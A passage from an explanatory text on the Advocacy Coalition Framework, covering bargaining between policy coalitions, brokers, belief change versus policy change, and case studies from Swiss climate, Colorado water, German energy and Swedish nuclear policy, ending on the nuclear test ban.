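If each side has an even chance of winning in court, going to court is worth 45 to each. Both prefer the package, so both sign. If a new judge raises A's chance of winning to 0.7, going to court is worth 61 to A, which is more than the package is worth, so A refuses to sign.

| A's chance of winning in court | Worth of court to A | Worth of court to B | Result |
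|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37 | 53 | B walks away |
| 0.5 | 45 | 45 | Both sign |
| 0.6 | 53 | 37 | A walks away |
| 0.7 | 61 | 29 | A walks away |

A has changed its estimate of its chances of winning, but neither side has changed any belief about the policy. Both sides sign only within a narrow range, when A's chance of winning is between about 46 and 56 percent.

A shift in the odds need not end the bargaining, however. When A's chance of winning is 0.7, going to court is worth 61 to A and 29 to B, or 90 in total, while the package is worth 98. If B also gives A something worth 13 to each of them, the package becomes worth 63 to A and 35 to B, and both again prefer it to court. The talks are more likely to fail for good if the parties have nothing to add to the package, or if B's members would see a worse deal as a betrayal.

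In the devil shift, each side exaggerates its opponent's power, which makes it keener to settle, and its opponent's malice, which makes it less keen. Suppose the true odds are even, but each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.4. Court then looks worth only 37 to each. Now suppose A judges the odds correctly but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B will break its promises and leave A with the status quo. The package is then worth only about 43 to A, which is less than going to court. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If both sides put their chance of winning at 0.6, which cannot be right for both, both will choose court.

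### What bargainers learn

People in a negotiation often learn about one another rather than about the problem. In *Systematising Policy Learning* (2013), Claire Dunlop and Claudio Radaelli distinguish learning through bargaining from learning that relies on experts, on open deliberation or on a hierarchy such as a court. They expect bargaining where the problem is fairly tractable but no participant has enough recognised authority to tell the others what to think. As a by-product of bargaining, participants learn what their opponents want most, what they would give up for it, and what would be lost if the talks broke down.

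In the worked example, A might discover that B cares far more about the date of a rule than about its strictness. That discovery could make a deal possible without changing what either side believes about the rule. It may still count as policy-oriented learning, since later versions of the framework include learning about political strategy. A study that reports "learning" among negotiators therefore needs to specify whether they learned how far their opponents would compromise or came to think their opponents were right.

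### What brokers do

Opponents may fail to find a deal that both would accept, because each has reason to hide how much it would concede. A policy broker can ask each side separately what it would accept, then propose terms that neither wants to suggest first. Network analysts have often associated brokers with policy entrepreneurs, since both benefit from connecting people who otherwise have little contact. Christopoulos and Ingold (2015), in *Exceptional or just well connected?*, set out to distinguish the two. In the framework, a broker mainly aims to contain conflict, while an entrepreneur typically has a project to promote.

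Brokering takes time and money, and Ingold and Varone argue in *Treating Policy Brokers Seriously* that brokers do it partly out of self-interest. They expect brokers to be agencies or parties that have weak, divided or moderate beliefs on an issue and stand to gain from a settlement. They also expect brokers to have more influence where opponents can easily block a decision, because each coalition then has reason to fear what the other might do.

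They tested these ideas on Swiss climate policy, using official documents and 50 interviews in 34 organisations. Switzerland's CO2 law of 2000 relied at first on voluntary measures and kept a carbon dioxide tax in reserve. When the voluntary measures proved insufficient to meet the law's target of a 10 percent cut in emissions, two coalitions proposed different responses. A pro-economy coalition of 11 organisations, mostly from industry and transport, wanted a "climate penny", a charge on motor fuel that a private foundation would manage. A pro-ecology coalition of nine, including environmental groups, left-wing parties and the federal environment office, wanted the tax.

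In 2005 the government chose both, applying the tax to heating fuels and other combustibles and the penny to motor fuels. Yet when Ingold surveyed the organisations that autumn, every member of the pro-ecology coalition ranked the penny last among four possible instruments, and all but one member of the pro-economy coalition ranked the tax last. Ingold and Varone class these preferences about instruments as secondary. So each coalition got its favourite instrument for part of the problem and had to accept its least favourite for the rest.

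Ingold and Varone identify two brokers. The Federal Office of Energy preferred a general tax with tradable permits, but gave this up and proposed the combination to avoid deadlock. It also hoped that the penny would strengthen its work with private partners, after the budget of its main programme had fallen by 40 percent. The Christian Democratic People's Party was split between the tax and the penny, and a compromise spared it from choosing while making it pivotal in Parliament.

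Much of the brokering happened in private. The energy office first suggested within the administration that the formal consultation include the combination as an option. Few of the organisations consulted supported it, but the energy office still recommended it to the government at an informal meeting. On the evening before the announcement, the responsible minister invited the head of the environment office and two business representatives to gauge their reactions. The coalitions had reason to settle because Parliament could block any tax by refusing to approve its rate, and opponents of a new law could threaten a referendum.

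This is good evidence that coalitions can reach a compromise without converging on secondary beliefs, but weaker evidence that the brokers caused it. Several participants credited the brokers, but a minister facing two blocked proposals might have thought of combining them without help. Ingold and Varone call the case a success story and recommend studying cases where brokers worked hard and failed. They also infer a devil shift from the coalitions' opposed preferences, conflictual relations and parliamentary deadlock, but none of these measures whether the coalitions exaggerated each other's power or malice.

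### Agreeing on procedure before substance

Opponents who disagree about a policy can sometimes agree on how to decide it. In joint fact-finding, for example, rivals choose the questions, researchers and methods before anyone knows the results. Having helped design the study, they find it harder to dismiss as biased. Even so, Weible and Sabatier found no greater reliance on empirical beliefs at Lake Tahoe after collaboration began. Koebele cites a study of marine aquaculture partnerships which found that high scientific certainty may even impede learning, possibly because it leaves less to deliberate about. If so, opponents should start joint research early, while the science is still uncertain.

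A decision rule also needs a fallback for when the parties fail to agree. Whoever prefers the fallback can stall to get it, whether it is the status quo or a strict rule imposed by a regulator. Much of the bargaining may therefore be over what the fallback is.

When an agreement's terms depend on a later measurement, people can sign it because they disagree about the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that residents and a waste company dispute whether a waste store is leaking. They agree that a laboratory will test the groundwater for three years. If contamination exceeds a set level, the company must rebuild the store, which is worth 20 to the residents and costs the company 20. Otherwise, the residents must accept an expansion, which is worth 20 to the company and costs the residents 20. The residents think the chance of contamination above that level is 80 percent and the company thinks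 it is 10 percent, so each side expects to gain.

Residents' expected gain = 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12

Company's expected gain = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16

Both sides expect to gain. If they agreed on the probability, their expected gains would add up to zero, and at least one side would have no reason to sign.

The parties have to settle the method and the threshold in advance, because the losing side will be tempted to discredit the laboratory once the results arrive. They also need something they can measure before the review date. Near misses might serve for disasters too rare to count, but the parties may disagree about how the two are related. Some people will refuse any threshold, such as a resident who thinks nobody should store waste near homes without consent, whatever the level of contamination.

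Review dates lower the stakes of an agreement because the losing side can try again in, say, five years. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also gives both coalitions a date to prepare for. A coalition that expects its odds to improve will want an early review, and its opponents will want a late one.

Brookings' *How to govern climate policy in a divided world* (2025) argues that climate policy can progress without complete agreement if governments have safety standards, ways to share costs, and procedures that people regard as legitimate. But such procedures are not neutral, and a coalition that distrusts experts may resist an expert panel as strongly as the policy itself.

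### Colorado's water roundtables

After a severe drought in 2002, Colorado tried to plan its water use by consensus. In 2005 its legislature created nine "basin roundtables", one for each of eight river basins and one for the Denver area. Farmers, environmentalists, recreation groups, industry, water suppliers and local governments all had seats. In 2013 the governor ordered a statewide water plan, which officials finished in November 2015 using the roundtables' proposals.

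Koebele interviewed 28 participants while the roundtables were preparing their contributions. Environmental and recreational members won support for protecting rivers by pointing to the benefits for local business. In the Colorado River basin, one participant said that downstream fruit and wine growers supported such projects because they wanted clean water. A participant from the Denver area said that nobody could expect people to change their core values in such a process, but that they had found a common interest in projects with several purposes. In other places, a common enemy mattered more. In the Rio Grande basin, for example, threats to export water brought together people who had little else in common.

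It also helped that each roundtable had state funds that its members could spend only by agreeing with one another. A participant from the Gunnison basin credited the funds with keeping the process going, because they gave the roundtables something they could actually do.

Some people also changed their minds while the bargaining went on. One environmentalist had thought it wasteful for farmers to flood their fields, but learned that much of the water runs off, refills the water table and feeds the river later in the season. This was persuasion on a narrow point of fact, as the framework would predict. The resulting plan alone does not show which projects gained support through persuasion and which through mutual advantage.

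The roundtables' agreements had no legal force of their own. One participant called the process "an exercise in futility" for that reason, while others thought control over state funds gave the roundtables real power. The interviews took place before the roundtables produced their plans, so the interviews are better evidence of how people worked together than of whether their agreements lasted.

Koebele (2017), in *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes*, added 12 interviews and a survey of 111 participants. People who had learned more also thought the process had produced more policy change, and people who already preferred collaborative decisions tended to learn more. However, people enthusiastic about collaboration may have answered all these questions favourably, and the policy change they perceived may differ from what officials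 changed. Given these limits, Koebele (2018), *Integrating collaborative governance theory with the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, is best read as a source of hypotheses. It offers three propositions about how coalitions behave in collaborative settings and illustrates them with the Colorado interviews. *Mitigating Conflict with Collaboration* (2023), by Koebele and Deserai Crow, examines how opponents in environmental governance can reach a negotiated agreement while their beliefs diverge.

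### The same outcome for different reasons

The growers and environmentalists who supported the same river projects had made what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In a 1995 article of that name, Sunstein observed that people often agree on a particular outcome without agreeing on the principle behind it. People who want to protect endangered species because they may be useful to humans can vote for the same law as people who think humans have no right to destroy them.

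Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who have to decide cases together despite deep disagreements about what law is for. By keeping to narrow grounds, they avoid settling those disagreements and show respect for colleagues who reason differently. The losing side also loses less, because the court has rejected its position in one case without rejecting its whole outlook. But Sunstein thought judges should sometimes go further, because an agreement on narrow grounds can be unjust, and sometimes only a more general argument will expose the injustice.

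In an incompletely theorized agreement, unlike a concession or a trade, the parties want the same outcome for different reasons. The Colorado growers and environmentalists both wanted clean headwaters, whereas the Swiss coalitions each accepted an instrument they disliked. An agreement like Colorado's should therefore depend less on each side's chances of gaining power. If the environmentalists gained power in the state, they would have no reason to cancel a project they wanted. The agreement is more vulnerable to new facts, however, because evidence may undermine only one side's reasons. If growers found a cheap way to filter their water, they might stop paying to protect the headwaters.

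### Weak deals, excluded critics and changing odds

Critics of consensus say that it produces weak deals, since anyone with a veto can remove whatever they dislike. The Swiss compromise partly supports this criticism. Ingold and Varone cite an assessment that the climate penny was too weak to meet the law's emissions target. But the compromise should be compared with what would have happened without it, and the pro-economy coalition could probably have blocked a tax on motor fuels. Negotiators can also avoid weak deals by adding issues to the negotiation. If each side trades something it values less for something it values more, the package can be stronger than any single measure they all agree on.

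A more troubling objection is that an apparent consensus may reflect who took part and who had the power to set the agenda. Policy & Politics' *Between win–win and the manufacturing of consent* (2025) describes research on how California implemented its legalisation of recreational cannabis. The process was formally open to everyone, but activist policy entrepreneurs often got their own agenda adopted instead of a balanced compromise. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare what each group wanted at the start with what it got, not just count signatures.

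Sabatier and Weible propose including every significant group and giving each a veto. This makes exclusion less likely but agreement harder, and it does not prevent critics from leaving. *Collaboration in a polarized context* (Swette, Huntsinger and Lambin, 2023) examines an attempt at collaboration over public forests in the American West. An alternate group formed, made the collaboration less effective and eventually derailed the policy process. Disputes are likely to continue even when everyone has joined. *A systematic review of conflict within collaborative governance* (Torfing, Payandeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 62 studies to examine where disagreements arise within such processes and how participants deal with them.

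Agreements may also collapse when the odds change, as in the worked example. Swette and colleagues found that local collaboration was vulnerable to political shifts at other levels of government. For instance, a company that expects a national law to override a state's rules has less reason to settle with campaigners in that state.

The parties can protect a deal by attaching penalties to leaving it. In the worked example, A gains 11 by abandoning the package when its chance of winning rises to 0.7. If A would lose 15 in forfeited funds and reputation by leaving, it will stay. But such penalties also make people more cautious about signing. Outright victories can be unstable too, since the winning coalition can lose everything when its opponents take office, so a deal that gives both sides something to defend may well last longer.

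### Can a concession become a belief?

People who accept a policy for tactical reasons may later come to believe in it. They have to explain the deal to their own members and may start to find their explanations convincing. Once the policy is in force, they may also find it less burdensome than they had feared. Working with former opponents could also change their beliefs. Kammerer and Ingold found that coordination made the policy core beliefs of Swiss climate organisations more alike.

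Research on self-persuasion gives some reason to doubt that bargaining changes the bargainers' beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another person that a boring task had been interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20, apparently because they had no other good explanation for what they had said. Negotiators who give way to escape a hurting stalemate, or to get something valuable in return, do have a good explanation. On this logic, the pressures that make bargaining succeed should also make it less likely to change the bargainers' minds.

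An organisation can come to believe in a concession even if none of its negotiators do, because the people who fought the rule retire and their successors may regard it as a normal part of the business. Any of these processes may have contributed to the convergence at Lake Tahoe.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to question the same people before a deal, soon after it, and again once the original pressure has gone. If a new government offered to repeal the rule on reporting leaks and the chemical association asked to keep it, the association's staff might have come to believe in the rule. But they might also have already paid for the monitoring equipment and want their competitors to have to buy it too.

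## When a change of belief becomes a change of policy

If the chemical association's staff come to believe in the rule on reporting leaks, the rule stays the same, because it is already in force. A legislature may also adopt a rule years after industry analysts have privately accepted that it would work. A change of belief alters policy only if it reaches people with the authority to act, at a time when nobody else can stop them.

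### Major and minor change

The framework's founders expected minor policy change to follow changes in secondary beliefs, and major change to follow changes in policy core beliefs. But major change can also happen without anyone changing their mind, if a coalition with different core beliefs replaces the one in charge. Sabatier and Weible explain that a shock can bring this about by moving money, public support and legal authority from one coalition to another. A shock can also make the dominant coalition rethink its own beliefs. In a recession, for example, supporters of strict regulation may reconsider what it costs the people it affects. A shock only makes major change possible, though, and it usually takes a skilful leader to bring that change about.

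The political scientist Peter Hall classified policy changes differently in a 1993 article on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. His three orders of change depend on which part of a policy changes, regardless of whose beliefs led to the change.

| Order | What changes | British example | Nearest category in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The setting of an instrument | A new tax rate in the annual budget | Minor |
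| Second | The instrument itself | Cash limits on public spending, from 1976 | Usually minor |
| Third | The goals and the ideas behind them | Control of inflation replaces full employment as the main aim | Major |

The two schemes can classify a ban differently. If a government replaces safety limits on a technology with a ban but still aims to protect public safety, Hall would call this a second-order change. Under Sabatier and Weible's definition, it could be a major change, because a ban can span the whole subsystem.

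Hall thought officials and experts could manage first- and second-order change largely on their own, by learning from the results of earlier policy. Third-order change involved politicians, the press and elections. British economists could not settle by argument whether to abandon Keynesian policy, so the outcome depended partly on whom politicians treated as an authority. Hall also warned that first- and second-order changes do not automatically lead to third-order change.

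### Attention as a rival explanation

Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in 1993, explains large policy shifts mainly by changes in attention. A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to specialists. These specialists often have a "policy monopoly", meaning that their understanding of the issue prevails and the institutions in charge reinforce it. While the monopoly lasts, policy changes in small steps. If the issue suddenly attracts wide attention, new people get involved and describe the problem differently, and policy may change a great deal in a short time.

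A shift in attention can reverse a decision without any change in belief. Suppose a legislator scores nuclear power at +6 for cheap electricity and −8 for the risk of accidents, and weights each score by the share of attention it gets. With 70 percent of the attention on electricity, the total is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8, or +1.8, and the legislator votes in favour. After an accident abroad, the legislator's attention is split equally. With the same scores, the total is now 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8, or −1, and the legislator votes against.

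A researcher who saw only the votes might report that the legislator had learned something from the accident. One way to distinguish learning from a shift in attention is to check whether the legislator later drifts back towards the old position. This should happen if only attention had shifted, because attention fades, whereas learning, as the framework defines it, lasts. *Crisis and Perspectives on Policy Change* notes that crises have a part in both theories, but that neither focuses mainly on what happens after a crisis.

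### How often each path appears

Jonathan Pierce, Holly Peterson and Katherine Hicks examined how scholars had used the framework's paths to policy change. Their review, *Policy Change* (2017), covers 148 policy processes from 67 journal articles published between 2007 and 2014. Policy changed in 131 and stayed the same in 17. The review includes the four paths in Sabatier and Weible's list and a fifth, in which a higher level of government imposes the change. The following counts come from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes on the article.

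| Path | Appears in cases of change (131) | Is the only path | Appears in cases of no change (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| External event | 78 (60%) | 20 | 10 (59%) |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 16 | 7 (41%) |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 13 | 2 (12%) |
| Imposed from above | 20 (15%) | 2 | 0 |
| Internal event | 13 (10%) | 1 | 1 (6%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because 71 of the changes involved more than one path. The most common pairing was an external event with learning, in 46 cases. Scholars could therefore rarely observe the effect of learning alone.

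External events were just as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed, so knowing that a shock had occurred would hardly help predict the outcome. They look like the most important path only if one ignores the cases of no change. Learning and negotiation were more common where policy changed. But there were only 17 cases of no change, and if scholars had noticed learning in two or three more of them, the gap in learning would have closed. Researchers also tend to pick cases in which something happened, and those who study an unchanged policy may not search as hard for learning.

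The evidence for the founders' rule is also thin. They expected external events to accompany major change and learning to accompany minor change. External events appeared in 64 percent of major changes and learning in 60 percent of minor ones, which Knowt describes as support. But these figures are barely higher than those for all changes, 60 percent for external events and 56 percent for learning. Scholars had also classified only 48 of the 131 changes as major or minor, although Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith considered the framework's clear criterion for distinguishing the two a major strength.

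It is also unclear what scholars meant by learning. Of the 73 changes they attributed to it, 24 involved a change of belief in the dominant coalition and 12 a change in a minority coalition, so at least 37 had no reported change of belief in either. Some of those may have involved learning about strategy, and in others the scholars may have left the belief change unstated. The number of changes attributed to learning is therefore a poor guide to how often a change of belief led to a change of policy.

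The dominant coalition's beliefs did differ between cases of policy change and cases of stasis. Scholars reported that these beliefs changed in 29 of the 131 cases of policy change and in none of the 17 cases of stasis. At the same rate, about four of the 17 would have shown a change. Scholars also reported that the beliefs hardened in 10 of the 17 cases of stasis, compared with 32 of the 131 cases of policy change. This pattern would be expected if the beliefs of the people in charge matter more than anyone else's. It may also reflect how scholars write, since "they became more convinced" is a natural explanation for a policy that did not change.

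Pierce, Peterson and Hicks could not establish the order of events in many of the cases. If a coalition revises its beliefs after losing a vote, the policy change may have caused the revision. Some of the categories also overlap. Public opinion, for instance, counts as both an external event and a coalition resource.

### Who can block a change

The founders hypothesized that the core of a government program will not change significantly while the coalition that created it remains in power, unless a higher level of government imposes the change. This is hard to test without a definition of "in power", because a coalition might hold the ministry but not the legislature, or lose an election but keep its allies on the courts.

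In *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023), Tim Heinmiller proposes a more exact definition based on George Tsebelis's work on veto players. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy, such as a president or the upper house of a legislature. While defenders of the status quo control at least one veto player, they can block major change through the normal procedures. Once they control none, major change becomes possible but not certain. Heinmiller borrows Hugh Heclo's distinction between "puzzling" (working out what to do) and "powering" (getting it done), and thinks scholars using the framework have paid less attention to powering.

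This is one reason why the same act of persuasion can change policy in one country and have no effect in another. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reform needs the consent of three veto players, and that its opponents have an even chance of controlling each one, independently of the others. If supporters win over one that opponents had controlled, the reform can go ahead only if opponents control neither of the other two, which has a probability of one in four. In a country with a single veto player, persuading that one is always enough.

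A veto also protects whatever happens if nobody acts, which is usually that the existing policy continues. But when a law is about to expire, its defenders need every veto player's consent to renew it, and a single refusal lets it lapse. A coalition defending a law can therefore become vulnerable as the expiry date approaches, even if it keeps the same allies.

Canada concentrates power in the executive, so some scholars have doubted whether coalitions there have much influence. *Can Advocacy Coalitions Be Difference-Making in Canadian Policy Processes?* compares two rounds of firearms legislation. The reform was minor in 1976–77, when only a gun rights coalition was active, and major in 1994–95, when a gun control coalition was active too. The study concludes that coalitions made a difference both times. But in 1989 a gunman had murdered 14 women at an engineering school in Montreal, and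 in 1993 a different party had come to power. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the new coalition's effect from the effects of the murders and the change of government.

### How a small change of belief can have a large effect

The founders' rule that small changes of belief go with small changes of policy is reasonable if policy reflects the average belief in a subsystem. But decisions often depend on one person or one disputed point, and then the size of a belief change is a poor predictor of its effect.

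The simplest case is an official who holds the deciding vote. Suppose a nine-member commission is divided four to four over whether to license a new type of reactor. The ninth member has no strong view on nuclear power but thinks the emergency plan would take too long to evacuate a nearby town. An engineer's report shows that the evacuation would take half as long, and the commission approves the reactor. One member's change of a secondary belief has changed the policy. The eight committed members might have read the same report without any effect on the outcome. Policy brokers, such as the energy office in the Swiss climate dispute, are often in the ninth member's position.

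A secondary belief can also block a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, coalition B valued the compromise package at 48 and a court case with even odds at 45. Suppose B instead values the package at 43 because it thinks inspections would reveal its trade secrets. B then prefers to go to court. If engineers from both sides find a way to inspect without revealing the secrets, B values the package at 48 again and signs. The belief lowered B's valuation by only 5 points, but that determined whether the whole package took effect. Solving the inspection problem secures the deal only if B's objection was genuine. If B promptly finds another reason to refuse, it was probably using the trade secrets as a pretext.

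Small changes can also accumulate. If a regulator lowers a pollution limit by 5 percent a year, after 20 years the limit is about 36 percent of what it was. Some factories that could meet the first few limits may have closed by then. A researcher might call the change major when comparing the first year with the last, but would find only minor change in any single year.

However, an accumulation of policy changes doesn't show that learning caused them. Germany accepted dual citizenship in three steps. In 1999 it introduced citizenship by birth in the country, but allowed dual citizenship only for a limited time. It removed the limit in 2014 and accepted dual citizenship fully in 2024. Weinmann (2026), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Opportunities*, lists changing beliefs among the explanations, along with shifts of power at the federal and state levels, public opinion and a brokered compromise.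 Each step may have made the next easier, but opponents of dual citizenship also had to lose the means to block it.

### Policies that create their own supporters

A modest policy can change who has resources years later. In 1990, when wind and solar power were tiny industries, a German law required utilities to buy renewable electricity at set prices. Schmid and colleagues studied the coalitions in German energy policy from 1983 to 2013. They mapped which organisations took similar positions in public debate, then traced what caused the coalitions to change. The coalition for renewable energy became larger and more diverse, while those for fossil fuels and nuclear power lost strength.

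They found that coalitions grew when new actors appeared or existing ones joined, and shrank when members disappeared or left. Two kinds of feedback from policy caused these changes. Resource feedback occurs when a policy gives some people income and takes it from others. Interpretive feedback occurs when a policy's results change what people think is possible or worthwhile. Interpretive feedback resembles learning, but a wind turbine manufacturer can join a coalition for the resources alone.

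A change in a secondary belief could therefore lead to a major policy change if it produced a law, the law produced an industry, and the industry later shifted the balance between coalitions. Nobody in the opposing coalition would have to be convinced. Schmid and colleagues chose German energy as an extreme case to build a theory, so their study doesn't show how often this happens. Many subsidies never create an industry strong enough to defend them. The process also takes decades, and by the end it is very hard to say how much of the outcome depended on the belief that began it.

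### Sweden after two nuclear accidents

The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 gave Swedish politicians new information about reactors, and policy changed after each. Before Three Mile Island, the Social Democrats supported nuclear power and had resisted calls for a referendum. Within days of the accident they agreed to hold one. All three options on the ballot in March 1980 involved eventually phasing out nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date. In 1988, after Chernobyl, parliament decided to close two reactors in 1995 and 1996, but the main parties abandoned that plan in 1991, and Sweden was still running reactors long after 2010.

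The Social Democrats' change of course could reflect learning, electoral strategy, or both. A partial meltdown in a modern American plant was a good reason to revise their estimate of the risk. But they changed course before investigators had worked out what had gone wrong, and an election was due that September. The issue divided their voters, and a referendum after the election kept it from dominating the campaign.

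Daniel Nohrstedt's earlier study had stressed party unity and votes. In 2010 he followed Swedish policy through both accidents and found that party interests mattered as well as learning. The two can also work together, since an accident may change voters' beliefs about reactors, and politicians may then respond to the voters without changing their own beliefs.

The accidents gave other countries much the same evidence about reactors, but their responses differed. France continued to build reactors after both accidents, while Italy closed its plants after Chernobyl. Evidence alone should have led countries with similar reactors to respond more alike, so differences in parties, voting rules and dependence on imported fuel must explain part of the variation. Learning could still have contributed in each country, since people with different prior beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions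 from the same accident.

### When interests change sides

About 1.6 million tonnes of munitions ended up in German waters after the Second World War. For decades, the authorities removed them only when they posed an immediate danger. Pechmann and Hinkel used interviews and documents to trace how policy moved towards systematic clearance between 2000 and 2021. At first one coalition dominated and maintained the status quo. Competing coalitions then formed, and finally the participants began to collaborate.

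Pechmann and Hinkel attribute much of the early lack of change to material beliefs, which are beliefs about short-term benefits to an actor or its group, such as money or political influence. Over time these interests aligned with aims such as protecting the environment, and people with either kind of motive pressed for clearance together. An official who had gained nothing from the subject might take it up once it offered influence, without changing their view of how dangerous the munitions were. Counting that official as persuaded would exaggerate the effect of evidence.

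Evidence may still have mattered indirectly. Someone had to show that the munitions were a lasting hazard before clearing them could become attractive to politicians or profitable to firms. Interest and learning can therefore both contribute to the same policy change, and a researcher has to ask what each participant would have done without the evidence, or without the prospect of political or financial gain.

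Their interviews also bear on the founders' hypothesis that purposive groups speak less freely than material ones. Pechmann and Hinkel found that both kinds of group may be constrained on their own core concerns and more flexible on the other's. By this account, an environmental group would find it easier to concede a point about jobs than one about marine life. A researcher could therefore mistake such a concession for a change of mind when the group made it because it had little to lose on that subject.

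### Disasters in 85 countries

The case studies leave open whether disasters generally lead to better policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, tested this with 85 countries that had reported their progress under an international agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers compared the change in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of natural disasters in the first period, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses, each relative to what was normal for that country.

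Most governments reported progress, with policy scores rising in 63 countries and falling in 17. But countries that had suffered unusually many or severe disasters improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Australia's deaths from natural hazards were nearly three times its long-term average, while Canada's were less than half its average. Neither country's policy score moved by more than 0.05. Chile and Japan, both rich countries with similar disaster impacts, reported very different amounts of change. The overall result held across several measures of severity and for comparisons with the previous 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

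The scores are weak evidence because governments scored themselves. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the reports of the two countries with the largest improvements, Chile and Swaziland, but that would not reveal whether disasters had led officials to score more strictly. A flood may teach officials how poor their warning system was, and they might then improve it and still give it a lower score than before. If this happened often, the study would underestimate the effect of disasters. Four years is also a short time by the framework's standards.

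The results are compatible with the framework, which does not hold that a shock is enough to change policy. They are evidence against the common assumption that a big enough disaster will force governments to act. They also agree with the review by Pierce, Peterson and Hicks, in which shocks were as common where policy stayed the same as where it changed. Both suggest that how people respond to a shock matters more than whether one occurs. Governments may spend their money on recovery instead of prevention, and leaders accused of failure may defend the old policy rather than examine it.

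### Are the hypotheses trivial?

Dowding bases the charge of triviality on inversion, or asking whether anyone would believe the opposite of a hypothesis. The hypothesis about coalitions in power does badly on this test because few people would expect the opposite, that governments often overturn the core of a program while its creators are still in charge.

The hypothesis about the paths has a similar problem. In its current form, the hypothesis is that major change requires an external event, an internal event, learning, a negotiated agreement or some combination of them. It is hard to imagine a major change that involved none of these, since something relevant has always happened somewhere in the preceding decade. Scholars identified no path for eight of the 131 changes in the review, but a defender of the framework could reply that they had not looked hard enough, which would be hard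 to disprove.

The original version allowed only for outside shocks, so one clear exception could disprove it. When Sabatier and Weible added paths to cover cases such as Lake Tahoe, they made the framework more accurate but harder to refute. They defend their revisions as normal scientific progress and say they want their concepts to be "clear enough to be proven wrong". They also reject the charge that the framework states the obvious, arguing that anyone can identify the sides in a dispute, but the framework is meant to explain how beliefs and policies change over long periods.

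A stronger reply is to make the hypotheses more specific. Heinmiller's version specifies exactly what counts as being in power. Part of it is true by definition, because a veto player is someone who can block a change. But it is an open question whether coalitions control veto players. A president might abandon allies of twenty years to win re-election, and if that happened regularly, coalitions would explain much less than the framework claims. Nohrstedt and Heinmiller (2024), in *Advocacy coalitions as political organizations*, concede that past research has mostly identified and described coalitions and largely overlooked their impact.

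Some of the hypotheses also pass Dowding's test. It would not be absurd to think that detailed evidence can undermine a core belief before anyone gives way on the details, and something like this seems to have happened in Danish pharmacy policy. Dowding considers scholars' historical case studies using the framework vital to understanding policy change, but objects that they describe particular events and do not confirm general laws.

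The framework's criteria do not fully prevent researchers from calling a belief core because it failed to change. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith wrote that the policy preferences at the core of a coalition's beliefs span the whole subsystem, are highly salient, and have been a major source of division for some time. A researcher can apply the first two criteria before a study begins. The third partly builds the conclusion into the definition, because people who have long been divided over something have not changed their minds about it. Researchers can still test the prediction that core beliefs resist change if they measure past division first and then follow what happens, but the prediction amounts to saying that old disagreements tend to last.

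The same circularity can affect research on policy change. If a researcher infers a change in core beliefs from the size of a policy change, no case can contradict the founders' rule. *Instruments as Belief-Driven Entities* argues that policymakers attach values and views of the problem to the instruments themselves, so the tiers of belief may not form a strict hierarchy.

Two teams working separately could avoid much of this. One would classify participants' beliefs from surveys taken before a decision and record which beliefs had changed. The other would classify the resulting policy change as major or minor without seeing the surveys. If major changes followed shifts in secondary beliefs as often as they followed shifts in core beliefs or changes in the dominant coalition, the founders' rule would be wrong.

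## Nuclear testing, ozone and dangerous pathogens

People can observe and argue about the results of most policies discussed so far, such as water plans and pharmacy rules. Policies on catastrophic risks give them much less to observe, which makes it harder for coalitions to learn and bargain.

The worst outcomes in these fields have usually never happened; no two nuclear-armed states, for instance, have fought a nuclear war. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that, in the absence of such a war, experts' theories and models shaped what leaders expected of nuclear war and of attempts to control it. Experts can therefore have unusual influence, but their opponents can also dismiss the models with little risk that events will prove the opponents wrong.

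Governments also have little room for trial and error. American compensatory education improved over a decade because its supporters could see what was going wrong. Nobody can learn about global pandemics that way, so people study near misses and small accidents instead. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used records of laboratory infections to estimate the risk from research on dangerous, transmissible flu viruses. They put the chance that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a year at roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done some of this research, replied that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than three million times Fouchier's, partly because he counted his own laboratory's precautions while they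 used average accident rates.

The harm may also fall mostly on people outside the subsystem. Suppose a country with 4 percent of the world's population has a risky program that is worth 1 unit to it and has an expected damage of 10 units, spread evenly over the world's population. The country's share of the damage is 0.4 units, so it gains 0.6 by going ahead. Its officials could fully accept their critics' estimate of the damage and still continue. Other countries might pay or threaten them to stop, but future generations can do neither, and a hurting stalemate puts pressure only on people who are there to negotiate.

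### The test ban and the trouble with earthquakes

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how fallout became the first argument for banning tests. In the United States, supporters of a ban included the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Hans Bethe. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence opposed it, as did the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing at once, while the United States and Britain wanted a system of controls first.

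Much of the dispute came to depend on whether distant instruments could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. If they could not, a country might cheat unless inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

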